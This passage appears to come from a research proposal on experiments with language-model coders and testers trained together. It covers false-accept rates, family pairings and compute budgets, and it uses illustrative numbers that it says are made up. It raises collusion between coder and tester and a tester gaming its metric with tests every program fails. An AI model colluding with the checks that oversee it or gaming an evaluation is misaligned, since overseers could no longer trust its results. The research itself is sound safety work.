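| First arrangement | Second arrangement | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | Separate copy, trained on the coder's latest programs | sharing weights |
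| Separate copy, trained on the coder's latest programs | Separate copy, trained on as many programs from a fixed pool | keeping up with the coder |
| Separate copy, trained on a fixed pool | Frozen copy | training the tester at all |
| Frozen tester from the coder's family | Frozen tester from another family | changing the family |

Training the coder on ground-truth tests would show how much it could have improved. Liang and colleagues point out that a tester trained against a live opponent also sees more wrong programs, so they recommend comparing it with a tester given the same number of examples from a fixed pool. This comparison shows whether the interaction itself helps.

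Comparing families takes extra care because two testers are rarely equally good. Using coders from both families as well solves this. The false-accept rates below are made up.

| | Qwen tester | Llama tester |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | 30% | 28% |
| Llama coder | 22% | 28% |

For the Qwen coder, switching to the Llama tester reduces false accepts by two points. For the Llama coder, switching to the Qwen tester reduces them by six. The average benefit of changing the family is therefore four points. The difference in strength between the testers cancels out because each serves once as the cross-family tester. The testers should be different models from the coders, because an exact copy may share more mistakes than another model in the same family.

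The main outcome should be false accepts on a fixed bank of wrong programs, measured with saved versions of the tester as in the collusion experiment proposed earlier. The bank also needs correct programs, because a tester could reduce false accepts by writing tests that every program fails.

The precautions that Liang and colleagues recommend for evaluating testers apply here too, though they are not a reason to freeze the tester while the coder trains. In practice, the bank should include wrong programs written by humans and by models from several families, for tasks that neither the coder nor the tester has trained on. Someone also has to establish which programs are wrong without relying on agreement between models, and Zhang's audit of leaky tests shows that this takes substantial work.

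The fixed bank shows whether the tests weaken, but it can't show staleness because its programs never change. To detect staleness, researchers would also run each saved tester on the coder's latest wrong programs.

| False accepts on the fixed bank | False accepts on the coder's latest wrong programs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rise | rise | the tester's tests have become weaker |
| steady | rise | the coder's remaining mistakes are harder for this tester to catch |
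| fall | steady | the tester is improving about as fast as the coder's mistakes get harder to catch |

A frozen black-box tester's results on the bank should vary only because of random sampling, so that variation would show how much noise to expect in the other testers' results.

Detecting a half-point difference in coding accuracy four times out of five would take about eight runs per arrangement, if the variation is like CoVer's. The full design has nine arrangements (ground truth, four in which the tester is the coder or a copy of it, and four pairings of coder and tester families), so it would need 72 runs. At 72 GPU-hours per run, which is what CoVer needed for a 7B model, the total would be about 5,200 GPU-hours. Smaller models would need fewer GPU-hours, and the results from the bank might be clear after far fewer runs.

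Researchers should run at least the first comparison both with and without a reference solution to correct the tests. Code-A1 found a gap of about one point with a reference. Without one, wrong expected outputs could reach the coder's reward, and the gap might be much larger or might even favour the shared model. To test for collusion, they would also need white-box self-play with a joint reward.
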